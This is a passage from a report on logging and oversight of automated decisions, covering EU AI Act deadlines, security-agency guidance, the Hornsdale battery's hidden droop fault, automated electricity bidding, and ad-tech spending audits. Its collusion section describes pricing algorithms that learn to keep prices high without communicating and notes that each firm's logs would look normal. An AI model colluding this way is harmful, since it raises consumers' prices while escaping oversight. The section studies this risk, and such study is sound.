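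Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers three months to use them. A system already in service by December is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

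Most cooling optimisers will probably fall outside these rules, because the amended law excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intends. But an AI system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this second test can catch systems that seem unrelated to safety.

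None of the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) concerns cooling. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre counts as a safety component, while tools that improve service quality and operations do not. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines does not count either, partly because separate safety systems keep working without it. By that reasoning, an optimiser like Google's, which has local limits and ordinary rules to fall back on, would not count. An AI whose failure could injure staff would. The case of an AI whose failure would only overheat servers is less clear, because the new definition of a safety component covers danger to property but the exception for optimisers refers only to health and safety. The draft came out in May, two months before the amendment became law, so the final guidance may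 settle this.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the draft, the rules apply only if a government has designated the operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. Cooling for a shopping centre is not on the infrastructure list, although product-safety law could make some building equipment high-risk from August 2028.

So a company that installs good limits and an independent fallback may have no duty under these rules to keep logs, even though it would need them to find waste or wear that occurs within the limits. Even for systems the rules do cover, six months of logs is too little to show whether a plant has become less efficient, because an engineer needs to compare this August with last August. Luo and colleagues' system used 50 readings and 12 settings every five minutes. That is about 6.5 million numbers a year, which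 would fit on the cheapest memory stick, so there is little reason to delete them after six months.

### Advice from the security agencies

CISA published its guidance on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from five other countries. It is advice, not law, and it applies whether or not the EU would call a system high-risk. The agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that investigators can separate its actions from those of people and other machines. They also want operators to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems, and to watch for drift. (How to choose alarm thresholds comes up again with the network failures at Amazon and Optus.)

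The agencies are more cautious about direct control than Google was in 2018. They advise operators to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which would make it harder for operators to take over.

Asking a person to approve 288 settings a day would bring back the workload that Google's operators complained about. The guidance suggests a more practical arrangement for AI that changes control logic, in which safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state trigger human intervention. In a cooling plant, the AI could adjust water temperatures by itself but wait for approval before starting or stopping a chiller. An operator would then have perhaps a dozen decisions a day, few enough to think about each one.

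## Grid batteries in Australia: a hidden settings fault and automated bids

A cooling plant runs all day, so an engineer reading its meters has a fair chance of noticing wasted energy. Equipment held ready for emergencies gives its owner much less to check. For nearly four months in 2019, the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a grid battery in South Australia, could not deliver the emergency power that its owner was selling. The cause was a wrong setting in ordinary control software that used no AI or machine learning.

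### A reserve that waits for trouble

The National Electricity Market, which covers eastern and southern Australia, runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles per second). When a large power station fails, the frequency falls. If it falls too far, equipment starts to disconnect and customers lose power. The market operator, AEMO, therefore pays generators and batteries to hold *contingency reserve*, power they will add or absorb when the frequency leaves its normal band of 49.85 to 50.15 hertz.

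In 2019 AEMO bought this reserve in five-minute blocks, as six separate services that raised or lowered the frequency over six seconds, sixty seconds or five minutes. The equipment measures the frequency and responds automatically, because a person could not react in time. Its owner earns a fee for standing ready, whether or not the equipment has to respond.

Hornsdale belongs to the French company Neoen and uses Tesla's batteries. In 2019 it could deliver 100 megawatts, and it provided about 15 percent of the mainland's contingency reserve, according to Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 2 Technical and Market Impact Case Study* (2023).

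*Droop* is the setting that determines how strongly a battery reacts to a change in frequency. It is the percentage by which the frequency must move beyond the normal band before the battery gives full power, so a higher droop means a weaker reaction. With a droop of 1.7 percent, or 0.85 hertz, the battery reaches full power at 49.0 hertz. With a droop of 3.7 percent, it would do so only at 48.0 hertz.

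The formula in AEMO's *Battery Energy Storage System guide to Contingency FCAS registration* (2023) gives the response at any frequency in between. If C is the battery's capacity and Δf is the distance from 50 hertz, the change in power is:

(100 / droop) × ((Δf − 0.15) / 50) × C

AEMO measures the upward reserve at 49.5 hertz, where Δf is 0.5. A 100-megawatt battery with a droop of 1.7 percent supplies (100 / 1.7) × (0.35 / 50) × 100, or 41.2 megawatts. With a droop of 3.7 percent, it supplies 18.9 megawatts.

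### From the update to the repair

Tesla updated the battery's firmware (the software built into a device) at 10.05 am on 23 July 2019. CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*, a summary of the court case by barristers, explains that the update left the droop at 3.7 percent instead of the agreed 1.7. AEMO kept paying Neoen for the 41 megawatts it continued to offer.

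On 9 October the 750-megawatt Kogan Creek power station in Queensland suddenly stopped. Hornsdale should have added 29 megawatts but delivered 13.4, according to RenewEconomy's *Tesla big battery fined for failing to deliver promised capacity*. That is 46 percent of the proper response, which matches the ratio of the correct setting to the wrong one (1.7 to 3.7). The formula gives both megawatt figures if the frequency fell to about 49.6 hertz, so the wrong setting is enough to explain the whole shortfall.

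It is less clear who noticed the fault. RenewEconomy credits Neoen with finding it and reporting it to AEMO. The regulator, the AER (2021), says only that AEMO alerted it to the problem after a grid disturbance, while Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* (2022) describes AEMO learning of it through the Kogan Creek failure. These accounts are compatible, and none attributes the discovery to a routine check. The fault had existed for 78 days when the Kogan Creek power station failed, and Tesla corrected the setting 36 days later, on 14 November.

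In June 2022 the Federal Court found that Hornsdale had failed to comply with 185,738 instructions from AEMO over 32,602 five-minute intervals, or nearly one per interval for each of six services. AEMO had paid 6.43 million Australian dollars for the reserve, and Hornsdale repaid 3.38 million. The court also imposed a penalty of 900,000 dollars, which the regulator and Hornsdale had jointly proposed. The judge counted the lack of performance monitoring against Hornsdale, but accepted that the fault was accidental and that the company acted as soon as it learned of it.

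### Why the records looked normal

The offer, instruction and payment recorded for each interval all agreed because they relied on the same registered capability. The battery's power readings showed nothing odd either. While the frequency stays inside the normal band, a battery adds no emergency power, whether its droop setting is right or wrong.

In those 114 days, the battery received almost no instruction it could have carried out in full. A reviewer who sampled 500 of the offers and instructions would still have found no fault, because none of them showed the true setting. The sampling formula used earlier for the parcels works only when a reviewer can recognise a bad case. A limit on the battery's actions, like those in the cooling plants, would not have helped either, because the battery did too little rather than too much.

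Small dips in frequency could have revealed the fault. At 49.80 hertz, a healthy battery would add 5.9 megawatts and the faulty one 2.7. But Hornsdale also charged and discharged to trade energy, so a gap of about three megawatts would be easy to overlook unless somebody calculated the expected response and compared it with the actual one.

Aurecon's figures show how well the battery could appear to perform to outside observers. Its 15 percent market share for 2019 counts the reserve AEMO had bought, whether or not anyone had tested it. The study also examined three real emergencies, in August 2018, November 2019 and January 2020, and found that the battery tracked the frequency accurately each time, but all three happened outside the fault period.

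On 16 November 2019, two days after the repair, South Australia lost its connection to the neighbouring state while exporting 308 megawatts, and the surplus pushed the frequency up to 50.85 hertz. The Hornsdale battery switched from discharging to charging, a swing of about 64 megawatts. With the faulty droop setting, the swing would have been about 29 megawatts.

How serious the fault was depends on the date. In pv magazine Australia's *Weekend read big battery breach* (2022), the economist Guillaume Roger says the October shortfall had no material effect on the grid, and the engineer Georgios Konstantinou doubts that any setting at Hornsdale would have made a difference after such a large loss. That seems right for 9 October, when the missing 15.6 megawatts were about 2 percent of what Kogan Creek could supply. But in the isolated South Australian grid, the missing 35 megawatts would have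 been 11 percent of the lost exports, on an evening when the state was already short of downward reserve.

Some people in the industry also thought the regulator was harder on a battery than on coal plants, but it later pursued conventional power stations for the same kind of failure. The AER (2023) reported penalties totalling 6 million dollars against two subsidiaries of the energy company AGL that had sold contingency reserve they could not fully provide. One subsidiary's breaches lasted almost two years, so this fault can go unnoticed in old equipment at least as easily as in new software.

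### Testing equipment that rarely acts

A test with a simulated frequency would have found the fault in minutes. AEMO requires this test when a battery registers to sell reserve. An engineer feeds the controller a simulated signal, holds it at 50 hertz for 20 seconds, and then lowers it by 0.125 hertz per second to 49.5 hertz. Instruments record the battery's power throughout. AEMO wants this upward test run from three starting points: charging at the rate used for reserve, idle, and partly charging. The downward test mirrors this.

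In this test, Hornsdale would have added 41 megawatts with the right droop setting and 19 after the update. The formula gives the correct output in advance, so spotting the difference takes no judgement. The test therefore provides the ground truth that the daily records lacked.

The battery had been approved at registration with a droop of 1.7 percent, but that approval gave no evidence about firmware installed later. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Contingency Frequency Control Ancillary Services (FCAS) Compliance Bulletin* (2022) now makes this point by treating firmware upgrades as changes to the plant. Under the bulletin, owners should consider before an upgrade whether it could affect the reserve, test the response afterwards, and fix any problem before they offer the reserve again.

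The AER also recommends automatic alerts when a setting changes. An alert on the droop value could have reached Neoen on the morning of the update, and it costs much less than a test. But engineers have to choose in advance which settings to watch, and an update might change how the controller behaves without changing the displayed value. Testing with the simulated signal would detect both kinds of change, but not a faulty frequency meter, because the signal replaces the meter's reading.

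To cover such gaps, the regulator expects owners to compare the actual response with the expected one every time the frequency leaves the normal band. One reason it gives for checking every event is that these events are rare, and owners are paid mostly for standing by. Where a simulated signal is impractical, AEMO allows the owner to temporarily narrow the frequency band that the battery ignores, so that ordinary small fluctuations trigger a response, and record an hour at each of three power levels.

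Testing after every update would have removed the whole delay in this case. Scheduled tests are also needed to catch faults with other causes, such as a technician's typing error. If tests run on the first of each month, a fault that starts on a random day stays hidden for about two weeks on average and a month at most. AEMO's *FCAS Registration Guides (BESS, and Wind Farms and Solar Farms) Consultation* (2026) proposed clearer requirements for proving a response at registration, and the final guides are due in September 2026.

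### How a battery changes its bids

Software also decides when grid batteries buy and sell energy and at what price. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a paper by staff at the AEMC, which writes the market's rules, describes the auction. Each supplier sets ten price bands for the day and says how many megawatts it offers in each. Every five minutes AEMO accepts the cheapest offers until they meet demand, and every supplier whose offer it accepts receives the price of the last offer needed.

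Band prices stay fixed for the day, but suppliers can move quantities between bands until just before AEMO runs the calculation. Such a change is called a *rebid*. Suppose a battery plans to sell 100 megawatts at 5.30 pm for 80 dollars a megawatt-hour. At 5.10 pm, a new forecast predicts a price of 900 dollars at 7 pm. The battery's software moves the 100 megawatts for 5.30 pm into a 1,000-dollar band, where AEMO probably won't need them, to save the charge for 7 pm.

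Batteries change their bids constantly because they run out of energy and forecasts change with the weather. Fluence (2026), which sells a widely used bidding system called Mosaic, told the regulator that Mosaic can update a battery's availability every five minutes for every remaining interval in AEMO's schedule. The AEMC paper cites a count of well over a million bids in October 2021.

A supplier must give AEMO a brief, specific and verifiable reason for each rebid, and must not make false or misleading bids. It must also keep a *contemporaneous record*, meaning notes or logs made at the time, which the regulator can ask to see.

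### The regulator's August 2026 bulletin

Automated systems now make "the vast majority" of rebids by batteries and renewable generators, according to the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026). The regulator defines *auto-bidding* as using an algorithm with pre-defined instructions or rules to set at least one part of a bid "with little or no human intervention". That part may be the price, the quantity, the timing or the decision to bid at all.

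The definition clearly covers ordinary automation, such as a program with a few hand-written rules. It also seems to cover a system like Mosaic, which forecasts prices with machine learning and then calculates the best bids within limits that people have set. It applies less clearly to a program that learns its own bidding rules from experience, the kind that matters most for the collusion problem discussed below.

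The AER suggests that records of automated rebids include the instructions the program relied on, the triggers for the rebid and their thresholds. System logs are enough if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each decision. For the battery above, the logged inputs might be a forecast price of 900 dollars and a charge level of 70 percent. The logic might be a rule to save energy whenever a later price is at least 200 dollars higher, and the output might be the move of 100 megawatts. An investigator could apply the rule to the inputs and check whether it produces that output.

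If a learned model produced the forecast, the log would not show why it predicted 900 dollars. An investigator can still compare several months of forecasts with the actual prices, which are known the same evening. This makes the forecasts much easier to check than the decisions in most of the cases in this report.

But a perfect bidding log would not have exposed the Hornsdale fault, because every entry would have listed 41 megawatts of reserve as an input and every bid would have followed correctly from that figure. The bulletin addresses this indirectly by advising companies to track updates and technical problems in the products and services they buy for bidding.

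The regulator is most concerned about arrangements in which automated bids go straight to AEMO and the company responsible cannot verify or adjust them. It does not ask for a person to approve each bid, which would be unworkable at this volume. A trader who can adjust the bids is a switch rather than a gate, in the terms used earlier.

Accounts differ on whether a trader is there to use the switch. Fluence says that every company has at least one trader on shift at all times. The AEMC staff had heard that some teams have a single trader overnight, or none if they use an auto-bidder, even though the rules require somebody to be available. The AEMC evidence is hearsay, and Fluence has an interest in how its customers appear. The regulator could settle the question fairly easily by asking for staff rosters.

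The bulletin has no legal force. Its suggestions about records will bind companies only if the AER writes them into its formal guideline on rebidding, and the AER (2026) has postponed revising the guideline until a related market reform is settled. But under existing duties, a company is responsible for every bid made in its name, and a software supplier involved in a breach can also be liable.

### Whether to label automated bids

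In its March consultation (AER, 2026), the regulator raised the idea of adding the code "AB" to the stated reason for any rebid made by an auto-bidder, but the bulletin leaves this out. In *Updates to the AER’s Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), SEC Energy, a company owned by the government of Victoria, supports the idea. It calls the code simple and effective, and expects it to help people tell whether an algorithm or a trader is behind a pattern of rebids.

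Fluence and Neoen opposed it, mainly because most bids combine human and automated work. A trader may change a price limit in the software, which then calculates and submits the rebid. At other times the trader chooses everything and the software only fills in the form. Fluence predicts that many companies would put "AB" on every bid. Neoen's *Updates to the AER’s Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) adds that the regulator should judge whether the reason for a rebid is valid, however the company produced it.

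The Justice and Equity Centre, an Australian law and policy group that speaks for disadvantaged consumers, took a different position. It accepts that AI bidding creates new risks and needs close monitoring. In its *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), it says labels might help to trace a problem after the fact, but it doubts they would reduce the one concrete risk it knows of, collusion between AI systems. It also fears that weak rules would give a misleading impression that somebody has the matter under control.

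The objection about mixed bids is a good one, though a clear definition could partly address it. For instance, the code could apply only when no person had touched the bid since the previous one. A bigger weakness is that nearly all battery rebids would carry the code, so a regulator would learn little from it. Marking the few bids that traders made by hand would be more informative. Fluence says traders stepped in on several days of very high prices in June 2025, and those are the days a regulator would most want to understand.

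A code identifying the software product would probably be more useful than "AB". Neoen concedes that the market could suffer if a large share of batteries relied on the same bidding product without proper separation between customers. The regulator could look for this if it knew which product had prepared each bid, but the "AB" label does not show whether two batteries use the same one.

SEC Energy also suggested that batteries could use one standard reason, such as "Autobidder Optimisation", and a single record for all their rebids. This would save work, but thousands of identical explanations would give an investigator nothing to check. The August bulletin takes the opposite approach and includes triggers and thresholds. Fluence told the regulator that the existing record-keeping is not a burden.

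### Harm that no company's log shows

*Tacit collusion* means that competitors keep prices high without any agreement, because each has learned that undercutting the others does not pay. Suppose four companies can each supply 250 megawatts at a running cost of 50 dollars a megawatt-hour. Demand is 950 megawatts, and the next cheapest supplier charges 120 dollars a megawatt-hour. If the four compete, they offer all their power at 50 dollars, which becomes the market price.

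If each of the four moves 25 megawatts into a band at 115 dollars, only 900 megawatts remain at 50 dollars. AEMO then has to accept some of the 115-dollar power, and all four receive 115 dollars per megawatt-hour for everything they sell. Each still sells 237.5 megawatts on average and earns about 15,400 dollars more per hour.

A company that undercuts the others by offering all its power at 50 dollars sells another 12.5 megawatts, which is worth about 68 dollars over five minutes. If the other three respond by doing the same, the price returns to 50 dollars, and the company loses nearly 1,290 dollars in every five-minute interval that follows. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable when the other companies' software detects it and responds within minutes.

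Each company's log would look fine, because it would show a program holding back a tenth of its power to maximize expected profit, without sending any message to a competitor. Even all four logs together would not prove collusion, because a shortage of cheap power can produce the same price. An investigator would need to know what the price would have been under competition, which nobody can observe.

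Fixed rules can interact badly too. The AEMC paper describes two sellers of a textbook on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price at 1.27 times the average of its competitors' prices, and the other at 0.9983 times the lowest. With only two sellers, each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 percent. At that rate, a price of 50 dollars reaches the book's peak of 23 million dollars in about 55 rounds. Both programs followed their rules correctly throughout, and this was hardly collusion, since nobody profited.

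The best field evidence in the AEMC paper comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that average margins rose by 9 percent after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29 percent where two stations shared a postcode area. One would expect tacit collusion to raise margins more in two-station areas, since a station with one local competitor can easily learn how it reacts. Still, margins are indirect evidence of collusion, and local petrol markets differ greatly from an electricity auction.

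Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied the mechanism in a simulated market, using programs that learn by *Q-learning*. Such a program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation, for example after a competitor's price cut. After every round it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + d × best estimate for the next situation)

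Here a is the learning speed and d is the weight on the future. If undercutting earns a good profit now but leads the competitor to charge little too, the last term is small and the estimate for undercutting falls. The program can therefore learn not to undercut high prices, even though nobody told it to collude. In the experiment, the programs "systematically learn to collude" without communicating. Learning is much easier in a simulation than on a grid, where demand and weather change all the time.

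### Whether this market is a likely setting

The AEMC staff consider the electricity market vulnerable. One megawatt-hour is as good as another, buyers can hardly cut their use when prices rise, and the ten largest companies generated nearly 80 percent of the power in 2023. Since 2021 competitors have met in the auction 288 times a day instead of 48, and commercial services analyse AEMO's published data to show what other suppliers are likely to do. (The staff wrote the paper in July 2024, but it came out more than a year later, according to WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025).)

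Fluence argues that bidding systems are not colluding and are unlikely to. Its software forecasts prices and then optimises within rules set by traders, whereas the programs in the experiments learn a strategy by trial and error. Its customers have different price limits, contracts and attitudes to risk, and the system keeps their batteries separate, so the software for one battery has no information about other customers' batteries. Fluence also says that black-box learning would be impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably keep them within physical limits.

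The point about today's software is the strongest of these, because a program that never learns from its competitors' reactions is much less likely to discover that undercutting fails. The separation of customers is weaker evidence, since tacit collusion works through public prices and doesn't require shared data. The claim about physical limits is also doubtful. The learned cooling controller in the previous section kept to dozens of hard limits on its actions, and a battery's software could presumably do the same.

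The AEMC paper itself gives a better reason for doubt. Many generators sell much of their power in advance at a fixed price. If each company in the example had sold 200 megawatts this way, the higher price would apply to only 37.5 megawatts, and the gain would shrink from $15,400 an hour to about $2,400. The AEMC staff expect this protection to weaken as old contracts expire and sustained high prices raise the fixed price in new ones. An article in RenewEconomy defends bidding algorithms more broadly, on the grounds that the batteries they run compete with the large generators and so reduce the concentration that makes collusion easier.

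None of this shows that tacit collusion has occurred in the Australian market. It would also be hard to detect, because it is difficult to compare actual prices with a competitive price. Investigators would not have to match records between companies, as they do for advertising auctions, because AEMO already receives every company's bids. The AEMC staff mention statistical screens for suspicious patterns, but warn that these need a great deal of data and work only after the fact. Examining the information an algorithm uses may not reveal whether it can learn to collude, and companies would resist resetting and retraining their software so that someone could test it.

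The Justice and Equity Centre wants the regulator to have new powers to examine bids in light of everything a company owns and how concentrated the market is. Looking at everything a company owns would help detect an abuse simpler than collusion, in which a company holds back its battery to raise the price its other power stations receive. A reviewer who looked only at the battery's bids would see a sensible decision to save energy. Detecting collusion between separate companies requires the wider view of the market.

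More openness could even make collusion easier. Programs learn to coordinate by watching each other, so the AEMC staff recommend giving the market no more information than efficient bidding requires. Competitors could see which bids come from software if the "AB" label were published, but not if it were kept in a record for the regulator. *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law* (Chan, 2021) also proposes less transparency in bidding, with a duty to notify the authorities about algorithms. It argues that Australian competition law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in this market. If so, a regulator could prove that collusion had happened and still have no penalty to seek.

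## Advertising auctions: tracing purchases through company logs

Each company that handles an online ad sale keeps its own records, so an advertiser who wants to know where the money went has to match entries across several companies' records. No single operator receives every company's bids, as one does in Australia's electricity market. The main problem in this section is that records don't match, which can happen whether the software uses machine learning or hand-written rules.

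### One sale, several sets of records

The shoe company from the first section would typically hire an agency, which sets up the campaign on a *buying platform* (demand-side platform), the software that reads bid requests and makes the bids. A *selling platform* (supply-side platform) offers the publisher's slots to buyers. The exchange that runs the auction is often part of the selling platform, so the two may share one set of records. The publisher's *ad server*, the program that decides what fills each slot, then puts the winning advert on the page. The money follows the same route, and most of the companies along it take a fee.

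| Company | What it typically records | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser and agency | Budget, invoices, later sales | Individual bids |
| Buying platform | Bid request, its own bid, notice of a win, amount charged | What the seller received |
| Exchange or selling platform | Competing bids, the winner, its own fee | What the advertiser paid in total |
| Publisher | Page, slot, advert shown, revenue | What the advertiser paid |

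Each showing of an advert is called an *impression*. To match one, an analyst takes the buying platform's row and looks for the selling platform's row for the same impression. This is a simple lookup if both rows contain the same identifier. Otherwise the analyst has to compare times, websites, advert sizes and prices. Suppose a news site shows 10 million adverts a day, or about 116 a second. If the two companies' clocks can differ by a second in either direction, each of the buyer's rows could match about 230 of the seller's by time alone. If one company stored only the date, each row could match any of the 10 million from that day.

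### The 2020 study

ISBA (2020), the trade body for British advertisers, hired the accounting firm PwC to find out how much of its members' money reached publishers. The study included 15 advertisers, such as Tesco and Unilever, 12 publishers, such as the Guardian, and the main platforms between the two groups. From 1 January to 20 March 2020, these publishers showed the advertisers' ads 267 million times. PwC matched 31 million of these impressions (12 percent) from buyer to seller.

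Some companies had stored only totals, which nobody can match to individual events. Others had the right records, but in incompatible formats. One timestamp was 1581900137000, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, which means 42 minutes past midnight on 17 February 2020. Another was 11.01.20, which could mean 11 January or 1 November and gives no time. One price had 19 decimal places and another had two. At two pounds per thousand adverts, each advert costs a fifth of a penny, so a company that rounds to whole pennies would record it as free.

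The best-known result is a breakdown of advertisers' spending, based only on the 31 million matched impressions. Of every 100 pounds advertisers spent, about 25 went to agencies, buying platforms and tools such as fraud checks. That should have left about 75 pounds for the selling side, but the selling platforms recorded only about 60. ISBA called the missing 15 pounds the *unknown delta*. Publishers received 51 pounds.

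The study did not show that the delta was theft, though people have sometimes taken it that way. PwC listed several possible causes, including hidden fees, currency conversion, resale between platforms and its own estimates where data was missing. Another was *bid shading*, in which software lowers a bid towards the least it needs to win, so the buyer's record may show a higher price than the seller received. The delta also ranged from zero to 86 percent between supply chains, which a single average hides.

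Matching also let PwC compare fees with contracts. Selling platforms' fees averaged about 14 percent of publisher revenue in the data and about 12 percent in the contracts. Later corrections to the accounts might remove that difference, but a publisher that saw only a monthly total would have had little chance of noticing it.

Up to four companies had to approve the release of a single data set, and some did not know whose permission they needed, which added nine months to the study. The advertisers paid a fixed fee to take part, and ISBA reported that the final cost was many times what they had contributed. If the study cost a million pounds, for example, tracing each matched impression would have cost about three pence, while the advert itself would have cost one penny even at a high price of ten pounds per thousand impressions.

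### What had changed by 2022

PwC repeated the exercise with 11 advertisers and 10 publishers. ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* reports that the match rate rose to 58 percent and the unknown delta fell to 3 percent. The work took nine months, half as long as the first study.

Birmingham (2023), in *‘Unknown delta’*, attributes the better matching to changes in the records and in access to them. Every platform in the study now supplied log-level data, so PwC had a row for each event on both sides. The data sets were more standardised, which meant fewer conversions between one company's "net revenue" and another's price per thousand. Companies also understood better what their contracts let them share. ISBA, which published an audit toolkit in February 2022, credits it with persuading more platforms to accept an advertiser's right to audit.

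The podcaster Ari Paparo suspected that much of the improvement came from the study's methods rather than from a change in how the money flowed. The change in method does not explain the fall in the delta, because when PwC recalculated the 2020 results with the new method, that year's delta rose from 15 to 17 percent. Better data could still explain a good part of the fall. On the recalculated figures, the delta fell by 14 points, but publishers' share rose by only eight, from 57 to 65 percent. The other six points must have shown up as identifiable fees, which grew from 26 to 32 percent of spending, so some of the missing money had probably been fees all along.

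The investor Eric Franchi suggested that advertisers had moved from open auctions to private deals, which are easier to follow. This can't be the main reason either, because the delta had fallen to 3 percent in open auctions alone, compared with 1 percent in private deals.

### The impressions nobody matched

The 2022 study began with 1.3 billion impressions, of which PwC matched 61 million. On that basis, the fraud researcher Augustine Fou told Birmingham that 96 percent of the adverts remained untraced, though the figure is closer to 95 percent. The match rate of 58 percent has a different denominator. If 61 million is 58 percent, PwC must have tried to match only about 105 million impressions.

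Most of the rest had probably appeared on sites outside the study. In 2020, ISBA noted that only 19 percent of the advertisers' impressions went to the participating publishers, and that the average advertiser appeared on more than 40,000 websites. PwC lacked publisher records for nearly all of those sites. Fou's figure therefore fairly describes how much an advertiser knows about its purchases, which is presumably what advertisers care about, but it is a poor measure of how well matching works when both sides supply logs.

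PwC argued that the unmatched impressions in the 2022 study would show similar results to the matched ones because both the data and the method had improved, a claim it had not made in 2020. This is plausible for impressions that failed to match because of rounding errors, but less so if platforms with hidden fees also tend to keep worse records. Suppose the unmatched 42 percent had an unknown delta of 17 percent, as in the recalculated 2020 figures. With equal spending per advert, the overall delta would be about 9 percent instead of 3, which would still be a large improvement. PwC could test its assumption by comparing the websites, prices and devices of matched and unmatched adverts, since the buyers' logs cover both.

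None of this helps with adverts on the other tens of thousands of sites. Both studies covered well-known advertisers and publishers, and ISBA warns against applying the results to the whole market. A spokesperson also told Birmingham that the 3 percent had depended on exceptional help from PwC's data scientists. An ordinary advertiser that asks for its logs won't have that help.

### From a single study to quarterly results

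In the United States, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) now matches logs continuously through its system, TAG TrustNet. The system collects records from advertisers and platforms and combines them into one record per impression, which ANA (2026) says happens in near real time. A company using it could spot within days a problem that a study like ISBA's would report the following year.

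The main figure in ANA (2026) is the share of spending that buys an acceptable advert, meaning one that is measurable, viewable, free of detected fraud and not on a page built mainly to carry adverts. In the second quarter of 2026, this share was a record 45.1 percent. Platform fees and other transaction costs took 27.2 percent, adverts that were never in view took 10.1 percent, and detected invalid traffic, such as visits by bots, took only 0.1 percent. Nearly all of the remaining 17.5 percent or so was probably spent on adverts that nobody could measure.

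The benchmark also corrects prices for quality:

price per thousand acceptable adverts = price per thousand bought / share that is acceptable

The lower-performing group of advertisers paid $6.55 per thousand adverts, but only 47.5 percent were acceptable, so the corrected price was $13.80 per thousand acceptable adverts. The higher-performing group paid $7.90, and 66 percent were acceptable, for a corrected price of $11.94. Invoices alone would have made the first group's adverts look like better value. But price patterns can change quickly, and one quarter earlier the higher-performing group had paid less even before the correction, so it would be rash to conclude that more expensive adverts are generally better value.

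The 0.1 percent figure for invalid traffic is best read as a minimum until a study with planted bots measures the detection rate. Software can count only the bots it recognises, and it counts a bot that behaves enough like a shopper as a person. Matching the buyer's and seller's logs does not help, because both logs may record the same sale of an advert that no human saw.

The benchmark also leaves out most advertisers. In the first quarter, it had 86 participating companies, 66 of them active, while the ANA has more than 1,600 members. Companies that volunteer their logs probably watch their spending more closely than others do, and not every advertiser can get its logs. An earlier ANA report contrasts the open web with "walled gardens", large platforms that sell their own space and allow less independent measurement. An advertiser who spends mostly on such platforms would learn little from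 the benchmark.

### What a useful log contains

The failures in 2020 suggest that a shared identifier would save the most work for anyone outside the company who checks records of unseen decisions. Each impression would get a random code when the slot first goes on sale, and every company would store it. Australia's competition regulator has proposed such a code, according to Birmingham, but the country's online-advertising trade body has raised privacy concerns. These concerns are reasonable because companies could use the code to pool what each knows about a reader. One remedy is to limit who may link the records and to give auditors only the codes, times and prices.

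The difference between companies' clocks must be smaller than the time between the events they record. Buyers in an auction may have only 80 milliseconds to respond. If an exchange rejects a bid as 20 milliseconds late but the bidder's log shows it arriving on time, timestamps from clocks that differ by 50 milliseconds cannot settle the dispute. Companies should also record the time zone and which event each timestamp marks, since a bid, a win and the appearance of the advert can be seconds apart.

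Another useful field is the version of the software that made the decision. Suppose prices rise by 4 percent in the last week of November. New auction code might be responsible, or Christmas shoppers. If the exchange introduces the code gradually and records the version in each row, an analyst can compare old and new code in the same hour, when demand is the same for both. A version field would likewise have dated the fault in the Hornsdale battery to the morning of the update. (The reasons behind an algorithm's bid need fields of their own, which the previous section described.)

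Companies also have to keep the rows long enough. If a buying platform deletes its rows after 60 days and permission to see them takes five months, even well-formatted rows will be gone before anyone can examine them. In the 2020 study, ISBA found that retention policies differed among participants. At 500 bytes a row, all 1.3 billion impressions would take 650 gigabytes, which fits on one hard disk, so storage is a poor reason to delete completed sales. Losing bids are far more numerous, and an exchange could reasonably keep a random sample of them.

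An exchange can make changes to old rows detectable by adding a *hash* to each row, a short code calculated from the row and the previous row's hash. If someone later changes a price, that row's hash and all later ones will no longer match. The exchange could hide a change by recalculating the hashes, so it should send each evening's final hash to an outsider, such as the advertiser's auditor. The auditor can then tell whether anyone has edited the rows since, but not whether they were true when the exchange wrote them.

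For that, the auditor needs a second party's record. In 2020, a buying platform's log could show 75 pounds leaving while a selling platform's log showed 60 pounds arriving, and each log made sense by itself. But the second record must come from a separate observation, which the matching records at Hornsdale did not. If a selling platform copies the price it gets from the buyer, a match between their logs is little evidence that the price is correct, and an auditor should check what reached the publisher's bank account.

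### What US courts require of Google

A fault in the rules of the auction may not show up even in two good logs. One of the practices at issue in the US government's case against Google was "last look", which let Google's exchange, AdX, see the best rival bid before it made its own. If the rival offered $2.00, AdX could win with $2.01. The record of that auction shows the higher bid winning, as it should. An investigator would have to compare thousands of auctions to notice how often AdX won by a cent. Google says it dropped the practice years ago.

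Two federal cases treat disclosure differently. In the case about Google's search engine, the court found in 2024 that Google had raised the price of text adverts by adjusting its auctions in ways that advertisers had trouble noticing. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to those auctions. He declined to make Google give advertisers more detailed data about individual searches, and provided for a technical committee to help oversee compliance. Both sides appealed early in 2026. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, notes that the judge in the other case still deferred to Mehta's ruling that September.

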